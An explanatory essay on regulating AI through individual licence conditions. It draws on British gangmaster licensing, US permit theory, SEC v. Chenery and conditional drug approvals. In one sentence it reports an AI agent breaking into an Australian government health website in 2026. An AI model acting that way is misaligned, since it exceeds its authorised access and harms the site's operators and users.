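# Governing fast-moving AI through conditions attached to individual licences and permits

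## Licences, conditions and fixed rules

A licence is an official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Officials issue licences, also called permits, authorisations or approvals, for activities as varied as selling a medicine, transmitting on a radio frequency and supplying workers to farms. A legislature can regulate an activity by writing a rule for everyone who engages in it, or by forbidding it in general and letting a regulator allow it, one applicant at a time, on terms the regulator writes into each licence. These terms, called licence conditions, bind only the holder of that licence, whereas a fixed statutory requirement binds everyone it covers and changes only when the legislature amends the law.

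Much of the appeal of licensing AI is that a regulator can often change one company's licence sooner than a parliament can change a statute. This speed advantage depends on details that vary considerably between licensing laws, such as the grounds on which the regulator may change a condition and what the licence holder may keep doing during an appeal.

### What makes something a licence

Two American law professors, Biber and Ruhl (2016), define a permit by six tests in *The Permit Power Revisited*. A statute must delegate the power to permit, expressly or by implication. An administrative body must exercise that power, and it must have discretion to refuse. A court must be able to review the decision. The decision must grant permission affirmatively, and the act it allows must be one that a statute would otherwise prohibit. The name on the document is irrelevant. The US Administrative Procedure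 Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, is similarly broad. It defines a license to include certificates, charters, registrations and any "other form of permission", and licensing to include amending and conditioning a licence as well as granting one.

The six tests draw distinctions that matter in practice. An AI developer might agree to show a new model to a government before release. If no law forbids release without the government's consent, the developer does not hold a permit, however official the arrangement feels. If officials can instead block the release but no court can review their reasons, the government has real control, but the arrangement still fails one of the tests.

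Permits fall between exemption, which allows an activity without permission, and prohibition, which bans it. A general permit is closer to an exemption. A regulator issues it in advance to everyone who meets stated criteria, and the activity is lawful unless the regulator withdraws approval. A specific permit is closer to a prohibition. A regulator grants it to one applicant after assessing that applicant's facts, and the activity is unlawful until then. Biber and Ruhl would choose between the two mainly by the risk of harm and how much cases differ.

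### The life of one licence

The British law on gangmasters, businesses that supply workers to farms, shellfish gatherers and food factories, is unrelated to AI, but it is short and its regulator publishes nearly every step it takes. Section 6 of the Gangmasters (Licensing) Act 2004 forbids anyone to act as a gangmaster without a licence. Section 7 lets the authority grant one "if it thinks fit", for whatever period it thinks fit, and section 7(5) makes the grant subject to "such conditions as the Authority considers appropriate". For most of the Act's life the authority was a separate public body. The Employment Rights Act 2025 replaced "Authority" with "Secretary of State" in these sections. Since 7 April 2026 a new body, the Fair Work Agency, has exercised the powers on the minister's behalf (Seery, 2026, *Regulations laid to enable Fair Work Agency to carry out enforcement actions*).

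A firm applies by naming a "principal authority", the person who runs it from day to day, and the Fair Work Agency checks that person and the firm with the tax office and other enforcement bodies. Inspectors may then visit, read the contracts and payroll the firm intends to use, and interview the manager. The agency scores the application using a points system set out in its decision policy. Failing a critical standard, such as paying the minimum wage, adds 30 points, and failing most of the others adds 8. An applicant with no points gets a licence. One with fewer than 30 gets a licence with additional conditions listing what it must put right. At 30 or more, the agency usually refuses. Before it closed, the previous authority, the GLAA, put the wait for a decision on a new licence at 25 working days.

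The licence lasts a year, and the holder's name goes on a public register. According to the Fair Work Agency's *Inspections and licensing decisions for gangmasters* (2026), inspectors visit when the firm reports that it has started to supply workers, when a complaint needs investigating and sometimes when the manager changes. They may come with or without warning, and they score what they find on the same scale. Some changes to the firm require a change to the licence. For instance, a new manager cannot take over until the agency has approved them. The firm can renew from six weeks before the licence expires. If it misses the expiry date, it must apply for a new licence, and it commits a crime if it supplies workers in the meantime.

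In exceptional cases, the agency may suspend a licence if the evidence points to revocation but the decision will take time. Revocation with immediate effect stops the business at once or within five working days, even if it appeals. Revocation without immediate effect gives the business 21 working days to stop, but a firm that appeals within 20 may carry on until the tribunal decides. The trade magazine Recruiter described one such case in *GLA revokes ‘worst ever’ agency’s licence claiming foul on appeal delay* (2013). In January 2013 inspectors found that Lloyds Management, a labour agency in the West Midlands, had failed 14 standards, seven of them critical. Its score was nine times the score at which a firm loses its licence, yet it traded for another ten months during its appeal.

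Under section 9 of the Act, the authority may modify or revoke a licence only with the holder's consent, or where the holder appears to have broken a condition or some requirement of the Act. The wide freedom in section 7(5) applies only when the authority grants the licence. An AI law on this pattern would let a regulator act against a developer that broke its licence terms. But if a compliant developer's model did something nobody foresaw, the regulator could not readily add a condition except by agreement or, probably, at the next renewal. A short licence term would therefore provide much of the flexibility that people expect from the power to vary licences.

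### Inside a condition

An enforceable condition has six parts: a trigger, a duty, proof of compliance, a deadline, a power to vary the condition and a sanction. Under one condition in the Gangmasters (Licensing Conditions) Rules 2009, for example, a licence holder must report significant changes to the details it gave when it applied.

When a licensed gangmaster firm undergoes a change such as the departure of its manager, it must notify the Fair Work Agency within 20 working days. The agency then sends a form for the proposed successor to complete and asks for evidence of identity, according to its *The changes gangmasters need to tell FWA about to keep a licence* (2026). Until the agency approves that person, only people already on the licence may supply workers, which gives the firm a reason to hurry. Late notice of a new manager carries 16 points, which stay on the licence for twelve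 months and count towards any inspection in that time. Those points alone have little effect on the firm, but two ordinary failures at 8 points each would bring the total to 32, enough to lose the licence. Anyone who suffers damage from the breach can also sue under rule 7 of the 2009 Rules.

How a condition can be changed depends on whether it applies to all licences or only one. This condition applies to every gangmaster, so the minister must make new rules to change its text. An additional condition on a single licence needs only a written notice to that holder, if section 9 allows it.

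Additional conditions also show how a sanction can escalate when a firm ignores an instruction addressed to it by name. Suppose inspectors find that a firm gives its workers no itemised payslips. That is an ordinary failure, worth 8 points, and the Fair Work Agency responds with a condition requiring the firm to issue proper payslips by a set date. Under the agency's licensing standards, missing that date is itself a critical failure, and the agency then revokes the licence, though without immediate effect.

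A condition is weaker if any of its parts is missing. If an AI developer were required to "test for dangerous capabilities", with no triggering event, date or agreed form of results, an inspector would have very little to check.

### Who writes the rule, and how fast it changes

Licence conditions are at one end of a range of instruments. The table lists these instruments from least to most individual, and its times are approximate.

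| Instrument | Who writes it | How long a change usually takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A year or more | Everyone it covers |
| Delegated legislation | A minister or agency, under a power in a statute | Weeks for the last formal steps, months or longer with drafting and consultation | Everyone it covers |
| Standards and guidance | An agency or a standards body | No fixed time; an agency can reissue its own guidance in days or leave it for years | Nobody directly, unless a law or licence makes them binding |
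| General permit | A regulator | Months where the law requires public consultation | Everyone who relies on it |
| Specific permit with its own conditions | A regulator, often after negotiation with the applicant | Weeks, or much longer if the holder appeals | The holder |

The dates in several rows come from the gangmaster licensing scheme. On 14 January 2025 a committee of MPs was debating the schedule that amends the 2004 Act, according to Hansard (2025), the record of parliamentary debates. The bill became law on 18 December, and the powers moved in April 2026. The change took almost fifteen months from that debate to take effect, although in the licensing sections it largely replaces one office-holder with another. The comparison is a little unfair, since those clauses were part of a very large employment bill. The original Act took even longer, and its ban on unlicensed gangmasters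 began to apply only in October 2006.

Delegated legislation moved faster. According to the publisher's record in TSO's *The Gangmasters (Licensing Conditions) Rules 2009* (2009), the old authority made the rules on 16 February, the government laid them before Parliament on 20 February and they took effect on 6 April. They replaced rules from 2006 and 2008. The process took seven weeks, not counting any earlier drafting. The European Commission can similarly use delegated acts to adjust parts of the EU AI Act without a new statute.

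A regulator that can change licence conditions quickly may not do so. The Fair Work Agency describes its current licensing standards as the replacement for a version issued in May 2012. Those standards also fit more than one row of the table, because they restate the 2009 Rules, add other legal duties and serve as the conditions of every licence. General permits can be slow to revoke. Biber and Ruhl point out that revoking one may require public notice and comment, so some US programmes rely on expiry instead. General permits under the Clean Water Act, for example, lapse after five years.

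### The pacing problem

The usual argument for moving down that table is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argued that science had accelerated while legal oversight had become "bogged down and slower". The Collingridge dilemma, an older difficulty restated in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), makes the problem worse. Early on, lawmakers can still steer a technology but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive.

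*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes why making rules is slow in the United States. Agencies must support a new rule with cost-benefit studies and other analyses, take it through executive review and prepare it for litigation, and their own lawyers remove whatever a judge might object to. Scholars call the resulting slowdown ossification. A rule against one form of online deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. On the account that Dickinson follows, these procedures have removed much of the clear advantage that rulemaking once had over deciding case by case.

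AI looks especially hard to govern with fixed rules. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, stresses that developers can update an AI system after release and people can find new uses for it, which undermines rules that prescribe how a product should behave. It also says that medicines and finance share many of AI's difficulties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that best practices for safeguards are not yet established and that developers use different safeguards, so a legislature that wanted to require one by name would struggle to choose. The report also notes that nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once its developer has published them, so a rule that arrives after publication is too late for that model.

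Technical markers that legislators write into law can go out of date. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, argues that the drafters of the EU AI Act repeatedly based rules on the technical approach of the day, which then changed. He makes a similar point about California's failed bill SB 1047, whose thresholds were based on training computation. Developers have since improved models considerably by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a measure of training computation does not capture.

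Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines two incidents from 2026, one in May at RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and one in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a health website run by the Australian government. The company has not said whether it reported the Australian break-in under the Act, and it did not report what happened at RubyGems. The institute thinks doubt about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. A regulator with licensing powers could have settled the doubt by naming such events in each developer's licence conditions, if it had thought of them in time or had the power to add them later.

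The other example compares a statute with an individual order. *The AI Republic?*, a commentary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, notes that Colorado delayed and narrowed its law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make one leading developer cut off foreign access to its two most capable models overnight. The contrast is striking, but it somewhat overstates the advantage of the order. Colorado's lawmakers had second thoughts, which is a different problem from slow procedure, and the federal government could act overnight only because export-control rules were already in force.

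Dickinson accepts that rulemaking is slow but, unlike most people who say so, concludes that legislatures should do less, because the general law of fraud, negligence and contract already applies to new technology and courts can adapt it as the facts come in. That seems right for many ordinary harms. The argument is weaker where the harm is too large to compensate or the act can't be undone, since courts usually step in afterwards, while a licence is required beforehand. His discussion of legal drafting also reveals a drawback of licensing. Precise rules take a lot of work to write, while broad tests such as reasonableness are easy to write but take a lot of work to apply. A licence condition can be as precise as a rule and can wait until the facts of the case are known, but the regulator has to repeat the work for each holder.

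## When deciding case by case works better than a general rule

Setting conditions separately for each licence holder makes sense if holders differ and a mistake about one of them could do serious harm. Biber and Ruhl's comparison of specific and general permits shows what a regulator gives up with either choice.

### General and specific permits compared

Before issuing a general permit, the agency picks a category of activity, studies the harm that activity is likely to cause and consults the public, without waiting for a firm to come forward. Some firms can then rely on the permit without telling anyone. The process for a specific permit starts with the applicant. The agency prepares little beforehand except procedures and standards, and begins its assessment when the application arrives, possibly with thousands of pages attached. Specific permits therefore cost less to set up than general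 permits but much more to run.

A general permit sets the same terms for everyone, so a firm has nothing to negotiate. With a specific permit, the firm and the agency negotiate towards terms that both can accept, and the agency has far more discretion over the result. Outsiders can often comment on the individual case too, whereas under a general permit the public can usually comment only while the agency is writing the permit. US water-pollution law does let any interested person ask for an individual permit in place of a general one, but Biber and Ruhl doubt that anyone would know to ask without regularly sifting through the notices that firms file.

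An agency can also mix the two, for example by demanding more information from firms that use a general permit. The risk is that a court will treat the agency's review of one firm's papers as an individual decision, which requires extra procedures. Biber and Ruhl say it is hard to predict at what point a court would do this.

Specific permits raise the cost of entering a business. Much of the cost is fixed, such as finding out which permits the law requires and compiling the first application, so it weighs most on small firms. Renewal is cheaper, which favours firms already in the market. In The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, Biber and Ruhl see some use in these costs, because burdensome paperwork can deter harmful activities that bring little benefit. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, disagreed, arguing that the charge should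 depend on the harm to other people and that a tax would be a better way to impose it, since a tax transfers money instead of wasting it on paperwork. The reviewer seems to be right, at least about AI. The richest developers could afford almost any application, so their paying for one would show little about whether their models were worth the risk.

Individual permits create paperwork, but the agency learns from the applications who is doing what and where, which helps it enforce the law. It can also combine the applications to see the state of a whole industry. A general permit produces less information, which is an advantage if the agency already knows enough or another regulator has collected the facts.

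Specific permits also let the agency tailor its terms to each case. Tailoring is worthwhile when the stakes are high and different terms would lead to different results. If every case carries the same risk whatever the terms, the agency gains nothing from studying each one, however large the risk. Biber and Ruhl therefore recommend specific permits where both harm and variation are high, general permits where both are low, and an intermediate form where only one is high. They allow exceptions, such as to protect small businesses or to avoid a political fight that would defeat the scheme, but they warn against relying on a single exception, especially a political one.

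### Epstein's attack and two replies

Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, attacked the power to permit in a 1995 article, *The Permit Power Meets the Constitution*. Biber and Ruhl report that he called it "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system" and condemned it as a "racket". According to a comment published with the Jotwell review, his reasoning is that if officials can grant permissions at their discretion, the government has a motive to prohibit everything first and then allow whatever it prefers.

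Biber and Ruhl agree with him that the power is vast, ripe for abuse and neglected by scholars. But they describe most of his critique as an incomplete caricature, because he wrote as if every permit were a specific one. A firm that meets the published terms of a general permit can go ahead without asking an official for a favour, so using general permits more widely would remove many of the opportunities for abuse that worried him. Johnston (2021) repeated the charge after their reply, using the word "racket" in *Environmental Permits* to describe how landowners must bargain with US regulators before they build on wetlands or in the habitat of endangered species.

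Epstein's argument is most persuasive where the activity is normally harmless and the prohibition exists mainly to create something to bargain over. It is weaker where the activity endangers people who never agreed to the risk. An AI law could cover either kind of activity. On these terms, it is easy to defend requiring permission to release a model that can break into company networks, but hard to defend requiring permission to summarise meetings with a chatbot.

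Environmental lawyers made the opposite complaint, that general permits let agencies be too lenient. In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) accepted Biber and Ruhl's theory but argued that the US Army Corps of Engineers, which decides who may fill in rivers and wetlands, often abuses these permits. The Corps has reasons to stretch them because they save staff time and reduce political complaints, and because environmental groups could not afford to challenge more than a few of the 52 nationwide permits then in force.

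Their example is Nationwide Permit 13, which covers sea walls and similar structures. Congress allowed general permits only for activities that do "minimal" harm, individually and in total, but did not define "minimal". The permit limits how much material a builder may place along the shore, but the Corps's district engineers can waive that limit by stating in writing that the harm will be minimal. Two of the three authors were not neutral, because they worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was then challenging this permit in court. However, readers can check the waiver in the permit itself.

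Other cases fit their account. Legal Planet's *Of Pipelines Protests and General Permits* (2016) describes a pipeline that the Corps approved under general permits, without a specific environmental review. The Corps treated it as a "small" project because only short portions needed the Corps's permission. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto permits for dredging and filling, but it has never vetoed a general permit, according to *The Case for Vetoing General Permits Under Section 404(c)*, a student note in Ecology Law Quarterly.

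The problem with the pipeline could also arise with AI permits. If a regulator defined a category by one measurable feature, such as the size of a single training run, developers would have an incentive to split their work into pieces below the threshold.

### The official American advice

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, turned Biber and Ruhl's research into official guidance. Its interest began when one of its officials, preparing for a 2013 meeting in Beijing about Chinese licensing reform, looked for American best practice to present and found very little scholarship (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2015). The conference hired the two professors as consultants and, on 4 December 2015, adopted Recommendation 2015-4, which does not bind any agency.

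The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015) lists eight conditions that favour general permits and eight that favour specific ones. An agency should lean towards general permits if effects are small and similar, if it wants to encourage the activity, and if it doesn't need to monitor firms closely. It should lean towards specific permits if effects are large or varied, or if it needs detailed information or discretion in enforcement. If the conditions conflict, it should consider a hybrid. The conference also suggests that Congress either choose the type of permit or require the agency to make findings on these conditions before choosing. Required findings would have given critics of the Army Corps of Engineers a firmer basis for litigation than the word "minimal".

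The conference and its consultants disagree about harms that are small individually but large in total. The conference counts a large cumulative impact as a reason for specific permits. In The Regulatory Review, Biber and Ruhl wrote that general permits are best suited to problems like greenhouse gases, the standard example of such a harm. The EPA once estimated that six million sources of greenhouse gases might need permits under the Clean Air Act, and they reasoned that no agency could study that many applications. An agency may therefore be unable to scrutinize each application closely even where doing so would be valuable under the conference's test.

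### Making policy one decision at a time

A regulator that decides case by case will eventually face a question that no rule answers. If it settles the question in one firm's licence, it has in effect made policy, and other firms will read that licence to see how the regulator is likely to treat them. US law has allowed agencies to make policy this way since the Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery* in 1947.

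The case concerned a utility company that needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to reorganise. While the SEC was considering their plans, the company's managers bought about 7.5% of its preferred shares on the open market. They committed no fraud, and no law or regulation forbade the purchases. The SEC still refused to approve the plan unless the managers gave up those shares at cost plus interest, which made its approval much like a licence with a condition attached.

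At first the SEC said it was following earlier court decisions. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that it had misread them and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations, and this time the Court upheld it. The Court gave three reasons why an agency may need to decide without a rule. The agency may face a problem it could not reasonably have foreseen, it may have too little experience to fix its tentative view in a rule, or the cases may vary too much for any rule to capture. The Court still thought agencies should fill gaps in a statute with general rules as far as possible, but it left the choice mainly to the agency.

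All three reasons apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. The second reason also implies that a regulator can begin with individual conditions and write a general rule once it has seen the same condition work for several developers.

The fairness objection is that the managers lost property for doing something lawful. The majority replied that every novel decision has some retroactive effect, and that an agency must weigh this against the harm of letting the conduct stand. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Frankfurter, dissented. He wrote that people should live under laws "that they may ascertain and abide by", and complained that the SEC had kept the power to forbid or overlook such purchases as it chose, without setting out its reasons in a rule. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the agency's experience with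 a problem that the majority itself said the agency had never faced before.

In *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, Lawson and Postell (2023) argue that later lawyers have read too much into the decision. Only four justices signed the opinion, and two took no part. Lawson and Postell want courts to presume that an agency may not create new law through individual decisions that take away life, liberty or property. They base this on their reading of the Constitution's original meaning, and they admit that a litigant who made the argument directly today would be "quixotic at best".

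Courts have nonetheless begun to set limits. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce a National Labor Relations Board order against the distiller Brown-Forman. The board had relied on a standard from an earlier case, *Cemex*, under which it would by default order an employer to bargain with the union whenever it set aside an election. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary, *Brown-Forman Corp. v. National Labor Relations Bd* (2026), the court found that the board had neither drawn the standard from the facts of *Cemex* nor needed it to resolve that dispute.

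The National Law Review reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had left the board free to choose between rules and individual decisions. The ruling matters because the board sets policy mainly through individual decisions, as Bloomberg Government's *Court Skepticism Over NLRB Labor Policy Power Set to Spread* points out. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to review a different appeals court's decision upholding the bargaining order against Cemex itself. That refusal sets no precedent, so the law remains unsettled.

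An American AI regulator would face fairly little legal risk in writing a condition for one developer's model and explaining why that model needed it, but more in using that developer's licence to announce a policy for the whole industry. Jackson's objection about retroactivity is less serious for most licence conditions than it was in *Chenery*, because the holder learns the terms before it acts. The objection becomes more serious if a developer learns what the regulator will require for release only after spending a fortune training the model.

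### An illustrative model

We can compare the two methods using a small model with invented numbers, where only the relationships between the numbers matter. Suppose each firm has a right requirement, such as the amount of safety testing that suits its product, which differs between firms and changes over time. The loss from a wrong requirement is the square of its distance from the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

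A general rule sets the same requirement for every firm. Suppose lawmakers set it at the average of what firms need on the day they make the rule. Firms' needs vary around that average with variance σ², so the requirement starts with a mean squared error of σ². The average then moves by δ each year, so after t years the rule differs from it by δt. The square of that difference averages δ²T²/3 over the T years between revisions.

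Loss from a general rule = σ² + δ²T²/3

A regulator that decides case by case tries to set the right requirement for each firm and keeps it up to date. Its random errors, which lead it to treat similar firms differently, add ν² to the expected loss. It may also be consistently too strict or too lenient by an amount b, for example because firms have persuaded it to be lenient, which adds b². Each review costs c.

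Loss from case-by-case decisions = ν² + b² + c

If σ = 2, δ = 1, ν = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 2, the loss from case-by-case decisions is 2.25 + 1 + 2 = 5.25. The loss from a general rule is 4 + 5.33 = 9.33 if lawmakers revise it every four years, but only 4.33 if they revise it every year. The two losses are equal when T²/3 = 1.25, so case-by-case decisions are better when the time between revisions, T, is longer than about 1.9 years.

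The break-even point depends heavily on the regulator's bias. If that bias doubles to b = 2, the rule is still the better choice unless lawmakers take more than about 3.6 years to revise it.

One assumption that favours the case-by-case method is that lawmakers write the rule for the present. If they can predict the drift, they can write it for the middle of the period, which cuts the drift term to δ²T²/12. The four-year rule's loss is then 5.33, almost the same as for case-by-case decisions. Much of the advantage of licensing in this model therefore comes from drift that lawmakers cannot predict.

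The other assumption is that the regulator keeps every licence up to date. Under the gangmaster law described above, a regulator can usually change a compliant firm's licence only by consent or at renewal. If licences ran for four years without any change, they would drift as much as a four-year rule, and their loss would rise to 10.58, which is higher than the rule's.

The model also leaves out the cost of writing the rule, the deterrent effect on small firms, the unfairness that Jackson complained of, and anything the regulator learns from one case that helps with the next. It treats a requirement that is too strict as exactly as bad as one that is too lenient by the same amount. That is plainly wrong for an AI model that could cause irreversible harm, and a regulator would want to err on the strict side under either method.

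### Few frontier developers, many deployers

The calculation so far weights every mistake equally. To account for higher or lower stakes, we can multiply or divide the losses from wrong requirements by ten, keeping the review cost at 2.

| Stakes | Rule revised every year | Rule revised every four years | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.33 | 9.33 | 5.25 |
| Ten times higher | 43.3 | 93.3 | 34.5 |
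| Ten times lower | 0.43 | 0.93 | 2.33 |

Case-by-case decisions work better than a general rule when the stakes are high, even if lawmakers revise the rule every year, because a review costs very little compared with a mistake. When the stakes are low, reviews cost more than the mistakes they prevent, so even a four-year-old rule works better.

Frontier developers resemble the high-stakes row. They are few, their models can do serious damage, and they use different safeguards, so a regulator could study each model thoroughly and would probably learn something from it. But a regulator that deals with the same few companies year after year may come to see things their way, which means a larger b in the formal model. With stakes ten times higher, a bias of 2 would raise the case-by-case loss to 64.5, which is still better than the four-year rule but clearly worse than the annual one. The case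 for licensing frontier developers therefore depends on the regulator staying independent as well as on legislatures being slow.

Most companies that deploy AI, by building it into their own products or using it in their work, belong in the low-stakes row, and there are far too many of them to license individually. The EPA faced a similar problem with greenhouse gas permits and tried to postpone them for all but the largest sources. Industry groups challenged the postponement. Biber and Ruhl think the groups were partly gambling that, if the agency had to license millions of businesses, the system would break down and the sources would escape regulation. A law that required a specific permit for every business chatbot would be open to the same tactic.

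A general permit suits these firms better. It could list the conditions for ordinary uses and require a short notice from the firm. The regulator could then demand a full application if the notice revealed an unusual risk. Some of the Corps's nationwide permits already work similarly. The Administrative Conference notes that a builder using one may have to submit detailed plans for limiting the damage and wait for direct authorisation, even though the permit is formally general.

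Notice would matter more for AI than for sea walls. Deployers can change how a system is used without any visible sign from outside, and the regulator would not know who was relying on a general permit that required no notice. Notices would also help with harms that are small at each firm but large in total, the point on which the conference and its consultants differ. If thousands of employers screened job applicants with the same flawed model, the regulator could see the scale of the problem from a register of notices but not from any single case.

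## Approval with evidence still owed: medicines and AI medical devices

Even after studying an application closely, a regulator may have to decide before good evidence exists. Drug regulators face this problem when a promising treatment for a deadly disease needs years of trials to show whether it works. They often approve the drug on condition that the company finishes the trials afterwards. Researchers have tracked these conditions for decades, so medicines are a good place to look for evidence on whether companies meet such conditions once they have approval.

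### Accelerated approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better, either directly or through a measurement, such as cholesterol, that reliably predicts one of these benefits. For a serious or life-threatening condition, it may instead rely on an unproven surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour size, that is only "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit, in the words of the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*.

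A company testing a drug that shrinks tumours often gives it to patients without a comparison group and counts how many respond. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, found that 70% of the FDA's 230 accelerated approvals for cancer up to August 2025 relied on such trials. Just over half of those approvals involved fewer than 100 participants.

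If the results persuade the FDA, it approves the drug for that particular use, called an indication. By the day of approval, it must set the terms of any confirmatory trial it requires, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company sells the drug while the trial runs. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial doesn't, the company can give up the approval, or the FDA can start proceedings to withdraw it.

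The cancer drug Avastin shows how a surrogate can mislead. The FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper for a US institute that assesses the value of medicines. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Surrogates are chosen to predict a drug's effect on the disease, and they reveal little about the harm it does elsewhere. Deaths from the treatment helped to cancel out any gain in survival. The FDA withdrew the breast cancer indication in 2011, eleven months after proposing to do so, but kept the drug's approval for other uses.

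### Yearly renewal in Europe

The EU has had a similar scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. The European Medicines Agency assesses the drug and the European Commission grants the authorisation. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists the four tests a drug must pass. Its benefits must outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, the company must be likely to supply full data later, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it immediately must exceed the risk of not yet having those data. The Commission attaches "specific obligations", usually trials with due dates, and converts the authorisation to a standard one once the company has met them.

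*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains that a European conditional authorisation lasts only one year and that the company must renew it annually. The main legal difference from the American scheme is that the European authorisation ends unless it is renewed, much like the one-year gangmaster licence, whereas an American approval continues until somebody ends it. The blood cancer drug belantamab mafodotin lost its European authorisation in December 2023, a little over three years after it was granted, following a recommendation not to renew.

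### Restricting how a drug is used

A confirmatory trial tests whether a drug works. When the FDA already knows that a drug works but can do serious harm, the condition has to control who takes it and how. Since 2007, US law has let the agency require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The mildest version is a leaflet for patients. The strictest can require doctors and pharmacies to be certified, limit the drug to certain clinics, or make each prescription depend on a laboratory test.

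Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne that causes birth defects, has one of the strict programmes. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all enrol, and patients who could become pregnant need regular negative pregnancy tests. The pharmacist must get authorisation from a central system before dispensing the drug. The company runs and pays for the programme, but doctors, pharmacists and patients do much of the work, even though they did not apply for the approval.

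The FDA can impose a REMS at approval, or later if new safety information justifies it, a power that the British gangmaster regulator largely lacks. It can also remove a REMS that is no longer needed. For years, pharmacists could dispense clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously reduce white blood cells, only after a check that the patient's blood tests were up to date. The FDA ended that programme in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary and made the drug harder to get. An AI regulator could similarly let developers offer a dangerous capability only to customers they had vetted, although people use chatbots directly, without an intermediary such as a pharmacist.

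### How often companies deliver

In a JAMA study, a team led by Ian Liu and Edward Cliff followed 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% were off the market and 15% were still awaiting a decision, according to the American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024). Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. That is 29 conversions and 20 proven benefits, so the FDA must have converted at least nine approvals without proof that patients lived longer or better.

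Later studies cover other groups of drugs. Liu's team repeated the study for diseases other than cancer, as AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (2025) reports. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* counts approvals in all fields. In *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) followed every cancer medicine given conditional authorisation in those years.

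| Source | Approvals studied | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR | 46 US cancer indications, 2013–2017, followed for a median of 6.3 years | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Du and colleagues | 161 US cancer approvals without a comparison group, 1992 to August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| AJMC | 50 US approvals outside cancer, 2013–2024 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 US approvals in all fields, 1992–2024 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
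| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 EU cancer medicines, 2017–2022, status in March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |
| Du and colleagues | 105 Chinese cancer approvals without a comparison group, to August 2025 | 24% | 2% | 74% |

The last column makes companies look worse than they are, because many pending studies are not yet due. China's scheme, for example, is young, and so are many of its approvals. A better measure is the share of pending studies that are past their deadline. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the US health department's inspector general looked at 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials in 2022 and found that 35 (34%) had trials past their original completion date. Du and colleagues found 18 of 67 pending approvals (27%) past their deadline in 2025.

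The European study lists each medicine's due dates, which allows a similar check. Of the 14 medicines still on conditional authorisation in March 2025, four had passed their last due date, though some of their manufacturers may have submitted a study that officials were still assessing. The other ten had not reached their last due date, mostly because the regulator had agreed to long deadlines. Across all 26 medicines, the median time from approval to the last due date was almost four years. European officials could end an authorisation at each yearly renewal but rarely did.

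Studies disagree about whether the American process is getting faster. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer indications fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu's team found that the time rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Part of the explanation may be that recent approvals enter the average only if they were converted quickly, which makes recent years look faster than they will prove to be. In both analyses, failed drugs now leave the market much sooner, after three to four years instead of nearly ten.

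Speed matters less if the evidence is weak. Of the 48 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2023 that the FDA had converted, only 40% relied on longer survival, according to AACR. Most of the others relied on slower tumour growth or tumour shrinkage, and in one case the confirmatory trial had failed. Outside cancer, 10 of 19 conversions relied on surrogates, and seven used the same measurement as the original approval, AJMC reports. A company that reuses the measurement has met its condition without answering the question it was meant to settle. Some surrogates are good, but reusing the same one is hard to defend because its uncertainty was the reason for requiring another trial.

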